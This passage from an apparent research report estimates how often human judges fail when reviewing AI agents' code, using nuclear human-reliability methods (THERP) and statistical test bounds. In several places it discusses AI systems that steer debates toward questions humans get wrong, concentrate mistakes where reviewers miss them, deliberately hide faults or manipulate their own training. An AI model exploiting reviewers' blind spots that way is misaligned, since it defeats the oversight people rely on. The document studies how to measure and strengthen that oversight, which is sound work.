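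The method avoids the problem of debate-induced questions because the reviewer writes her list of requirements before the AI system answers, then draws from it at random. She may also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of her checks remains random. If that share is half, each round of the schedule review is guaranteed only at least a 2.5% chance of exposing a conflict, so she needs about twice as many rounds.

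The engineer could use this method on the original honesty-test script by drawing transcripts at random and checking whether each one appears in the results. If the script drops 4% of them, 75 correct checks will find a missing transcript 95% of the time. But she has to decide beforehand that every transcript should appear. If she thinks length limits are harmless, she may require only valid transcripts to appear, and a missing long one would then pass.

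The value of c also has to hold for every check, no matter what the AI system has said beforehand. If a persuasive system could reduce c to 20% on some kind of check, a false claim might pass that check 80% of the time, even if a correct check would always expose it. Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol only with AI models in both roles, so they have no estimate of c for people.

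## Putting a number on judge error in a safety case

Irving's overruling rule needs a value for ε, and Zhang and colleagues' protocol needs the probability that a person carries out a check correctly. Nobody has measured either for people who judge AI research. Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, because a reactor's safety analysis has to account for how often operators will misread a gauge or leave the wrong valve open. Their field, human reliability analysis (HRA), has methods for estimating such figures and some evidence of how wrong the estimates can be.

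### How THERP builds an error rate

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst who uses it:

1. breaks a task into steps and lists the ways each can go wrong
2. looks up a basic error probability for each step
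3. adjusts it for stress, workload and experience
4. adjusts it again for dependence between steps or people
5. multiplies the probabilities along each branch of a tree of possible outcomes and adds up the branches that end in failure.

The handbook's general error rate for a simple slip is 0.3%. Moderately high stress doubles the rate for step-by-step work and multiplies it by five for work that requires continual decisions, or by ten if the person doing that work is a novice. Very low stress, as on a dull shift, also doubles it. For an extreme emergency, the handbook gives an error rate of 25% instead of a multiplier.

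Suppose the engineer checks the honesty-test script by comparing the number of transcripts with the number of results. In this hypothetical, she forgets to do this 0.2% of the time and misreads a count 0.3% of the time, for a total error rate of 0.5%. A tight deadline doubles that to 1%. A colleague with the same 1% error rate then repeats the check. If their errors were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 reviews.

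People who work together rarely fail independently, so THERP raises the second person's error probability once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the handbook's five equations into one, which amounts to

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = k + a(1 − k)

where k is the second person's basic error probability and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1.

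| Dependence | a | Second checker fails once the first has failed (k = 1%) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

With moderate dependence, the two engineers both fail 15 times in 10,000 reviews instead of once. When two people have the same basic error rate, a is the correlation between their errors. The correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 that Yang, Hou and Yang found between repeated verdicts from one AI judge would therefore all exceed the level for high dependence.

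A single earlier mistake can also make later ones depend on each other. In one of the handbook's examples, a technician adjusts three safety settings on a reactor. If he had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, he would get all three wrong once in a million jobs. But he also has a 1% chance of setting up his test equipment wrongly, which makes all three settings wrong unless he notices. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of these set-up errors are small, and that he misses 10% of the small ones and 0.1% of the large ones. He therefore gets all three wrong about once in 2,000 jobs. Similarly, an engineer's belief that length limits are harmless affects every check that relies on it.

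Swain and Guttmann call a joint error probability of about one in 100,000 unbelievably low for most human actions. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, a risk of catastrophe becomes unacceptable at one in ten million a year, a hundred times lower. Human checking could contribute to an argument that a risk is that low, but could not credibly support the claim alone.

### What a second checker adds

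The handbook estimates that someone who checks another person's work misses 10% of errors with a checklist and 20% without one. A checker who takes her own measurements misses only 1%. A second checker misses half of the errors that get past the first, and analysts should give no credit for a third checker in routine work, because later checkers do not expect to find anything.

These figures assume that the checker can see the fault without having to interpret anything. Judges of AI research have to interpret much of what they read, so the figures are probably too optimistic for them. The figures are also partly guesswork, because Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production.

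Inspectors may also fail to carry out a check as written. At one assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann describe, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened and then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, he asked the assembler for the right figure, looked over the assembler's shoulder and said "OK". An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

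Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives a rough value of *a* for people who back up an automatic check. The testers missed 86.4% of all the commands, but 94.8% of those the automatic check also missed, which makes *a* about 0.62. This estimate rests on only six refusals, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.86. The testers may have missed more of the second group because some commands are hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* describes this effect in pairs of computer programs.

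### How well the predictions matched real errors

In a 1997 study, analysts used THERP and two similar methods to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. On average, 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, according to *Estimating the impact of label design*. By that standard, an estimate of 1% would count as precise even if people failed 10% of the time.

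The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a more realistic test. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how 14 reactor crews would perform in simulated emergencies in Norway, without seeing the crews' results. In a routine version of one emergency, all 14 crews identified and isolated a leaking steam generator. When the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak also failed, seven crews did not meet the study's strict criteria for identifying and isolating it.

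Many teams' estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. Some teams had not considered how the crews would work out what was wrong, and others correctly identified the difficulties but did not raise their estimates to match. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of 10 to 100, even after the highest and lowest were excluded. No method was consistently cautious, so a developer could not ensure a safe figure by choosing a method known for high estimates.

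THERP's approach to dependence was too pessimistic in one scenario. Some crews were late in starting an emergency cooling procedure, and most teams took this as a sign that the crews would probably miss the next deadline too. But all of those crews started it before the reactor core would have been damaged, because by then they had more time and clearer signs of trouble. Similarly, a second judge who runs the script on new data should be less likely to repeat the first judge's mistake than one who reads the same transcript. In 2021 the NRC published a model that accounts for how the first failure changes the next person's situation.

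Yang and Park point out that the handbook's values for a had no documented basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own estimates of a, for eight pairs of steps that student operators carried out on a simulator, range from 0.20 to 1.00. But each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which a student failed both steps. They also assumed a basic error rate of 0.1%, although students failed some steps a third of the time. For one pair, using the students' actual failure rate on the second step would lower a from 0.53 to about 0.30.

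Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy, lists other common complaints about THERP, including that it is outdated, has no model of how people think and adjusts only for stress. The last complaint is overstated, since the handbook also adjusts for experience. The lack of a model of thinking is a more serious problem for AI safety, because most of the handbook's figures are for slips, such as skipping a valve on a list, and being convinced by a bad argument is not a slip.

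Reactors can tolerate these uncertainties partly because they do not depend on any one person. Swain and Guttmann note that changing the assumed spread of human error rates often has little effect on the overall result, perhaps because a well-designed plant offers so many chances to recover from errors. An AI developer could aim for the same robustness by using judges only where the deployment would still be safe if the judges' error rate were ten times the estimate.

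### From test questions to an error bound

Instead of building an error rate from a handbook, a developer can test its own judges. If a judge answers n independent test questions without a mistake, the highest error rate p that is consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

or approximately p = 3/n. A perfect score on 300 questions supports an error rate of at most about 1%, and 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. "95% confidence" here means that a judge with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. To support one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million questions.

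A judge has to be much better than 1% to have a good chance of passing.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors on 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A longer test can allow some mistakes. The developer can still claim an error rate of at most 1% if the judge makes one mistake on 473 questions, two on 628 or three on 773. The developer has to choose the test's length in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

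The questions also have to test for the error that matters, which in a safety case is usually accepting a faulty output. If only half of the 300 test outputs are faulty, a perfect score puts an upper bound of 2% on the false acceptance rate, not 1%.

Related questions also provide less information. Suppose the 300 questions cover only 30 scripts, ten per script, and errors on the same script have a correlation of 0.5. Under the beta-binomial model used earlier for panels, a perfect score then supports only the claim that the judge's error rate is below 3.4%.

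### What breaks the inference

**Unrepresentative questions.** The bound covers only the kinds of question in the test. If 5% of the questions in real use are of another kind, the judge could get them all wrong, and the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not, which a test based on human mistakes would leave out. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer looking for faulty code might never consider the file's name.

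An adversarial debater can steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval also concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes where reviewers miss them, even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 outputs. The engineer catches 990 and misses ten, so her miss rate is 1%. Training on her verdicts then eliminates 99% of the mistakes of the kinds she catches, but none of the kinds she misses. In another 100,000 outputs, the agent makes about ten of each, so her miss rate is now 50%, even though her judgment is no worse and the agent makes far fewer mistakes. A test based on the agent's old mistakes would still put her miss rate at 1%. If training also rewards the agent for making more of the mistakes she misses, the number she accepts will rise as well.

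**Wrong answer keys.** A perfect score shows only that the judge agreed with the key. If the key is wrong on 1% of questions because the people who wrote it share the judge's beliefs, the upper limit on her true error rate rises from 1% to 2%. If the key's mistakes are instead unrelated to the judge's beliefs, a judge who answers every question correctly will appear to make about three errors in 300 questions. The developer should have someone investigate each disagreement without assuming that the key is right.

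The judge's error rate can drift, because she may become tired or complacent and the AI system will change. If her error rate rises to 5%, a developer who scores 20 verdicts a week will need about three weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. One mistake would be weak evidence that her error rate had risen, because a judge who still errs only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one in those 60 verdicts.

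Nobody can write an answer key for questions such as how much a set of honesty tests reveals about a model's future behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes. Developers could test non-experts on questions that experts can answer, or use completed research projects whose results were published after the AI model's training cutoff. Both would show whether judges can recognise answers that experts already accept, but would miss any mistakes that the experts share.

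Nuclear engineers can learn from incidents and simulators, but alignment researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, have no equally safe way to correct their mistakes by trial and error.

### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

A safety case will rarely rest on one judge, so the developer also has to combine the judge's verdicts with other evidence. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers that share an assumption, the dependence is fairly easy to understand once someone points out the assumption. But they warn that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated.

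Suppose that three kinds of review each miss 10% of faults. The developer compares them two at a time and finds that each pair misses the same fault 1% of the time, the rate expected if their errors are independent. If all three were independent, they would all miss the same fault 0.1% of the time. But the results for pairs would look the same if all three missed the same 1% of faults, which is ten times as many. The developer can detect this only by testing all three reviews on the same faults.

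The dependence between papers' errors can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a new model that learns to manipulate its own training. All the papers that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once, even if their errors had seemed unrelated before.

One proposal is to borrow Bayesian belief networks from existing safety-case practice. These are diagrams that show which uncertain claims depend on which others, and how strongly. A network would prevent the developer from counting a known shared assumption more than once, but it cannot include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the network, but if an AI agent selects the papers, the developer has to trust its selection.

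### A worked claim for one deployment

Suppose an AI company uses an agent in a sealed datacentre to write about 1,000 scripts a year for testing new models. Other staff repeat any test that affects a decision to release a model, so one faulty script should not cause a disaster. The company makes this claim about its reviewers:

*If a script leaves out transcripts or counts them twice, the reviewers will accept it at most 5% of the time.*

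| Entry | What the company would state | Can today's evidence fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question domain | Whether a script of up to 4,000 lines counts every transcript exactly once | **Yes.** The company can plant faults to create questions with known answers. |
| Judge procedure | Two engineers separately judge a debate about the script, with half an hour each and access to the data. If either objects, a third person audits it in full. | **Partly.** Experiments have tested debate and access to evidence, but not this procedure. |
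| Tested error rate | At most 1%, from no acceptances among 300 faulty scripts | **No.** Nobody has run this test. |
| Margin for adversarial questions | Five times the tested rate, or 5%, provided that reviewers accept no more than eight of 300 scripts designed to fool them | **No.** There is no good estimate of how far training against human judges would raise their error rate. |
| Monitoring | Five planted faults a week, and a full audit of one accepted script in 20 | **Partly.** Airports use planted test items, but these cover only known kinds of fault. |
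| Result that voids the claim | Reviewers miss three of 60 planted faults, or an audit finds a fault that the agent seems to have hidden deliberately | **Yes.** The company can set these limits now. |

The 1% limit applies to the two engineers together. Because the company tests them as a pair, it does not have to guess how far their errors depend on each other, as an analyst using THERP would. The engineers might well fail the test. In the closest experiment described earlier, programmers working with an AI agent missed 43 of 71 silent defects, although they worked alone and had no debate to help them.

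The fivefold margin was chosen rather than measured, and the adversarial test is meant to check it. If reviewers accept no more than eight of the 300 scripts, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, but only for attackers like those who wrote the scripts. A later version of the agent might find better tricks, so the company would have to repeat the test before using a new version.

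Planting 60 faults at five a week takes 12 weeks. If the reviewers' true miss rate is still 1%, there is about a 2% chance that they miss three or more, which would void the claim by mistake. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance that they miss three or more is about 95%. The agent would write around 230 scripts in those 12 weeks, so the company could rely on poor reviews for months before this check revealed the problem.

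The full audits can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, but they are a weaker statistical check. If the company audits 50 accepted scripts in a year and finds nothing wrong, up to 6% of all accepted scripts could still be faulty.

If 2% of the agent's scripts are faulty and reviewers miss 5% of those, they accept about one faulty script a year. That is an average, and the failures could still cluster on one research question, so the company would also need evidence that several faulty scripts on the same question could not cause serious harm.

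The initial tests would be affordable. They would use 300 ordinary faulty scripts, 300 adversarial ones and 300 sound ones to measure false alarms. If two engineers each spent half an hour on every script, the reviews would take 900 working hours, plus the time to prepare the scripts. A larger budget would not make the same kind of test possible for the claim that a new model is not scheming, because nobody can yet assemble 300 representative cases in which the right answer is known.
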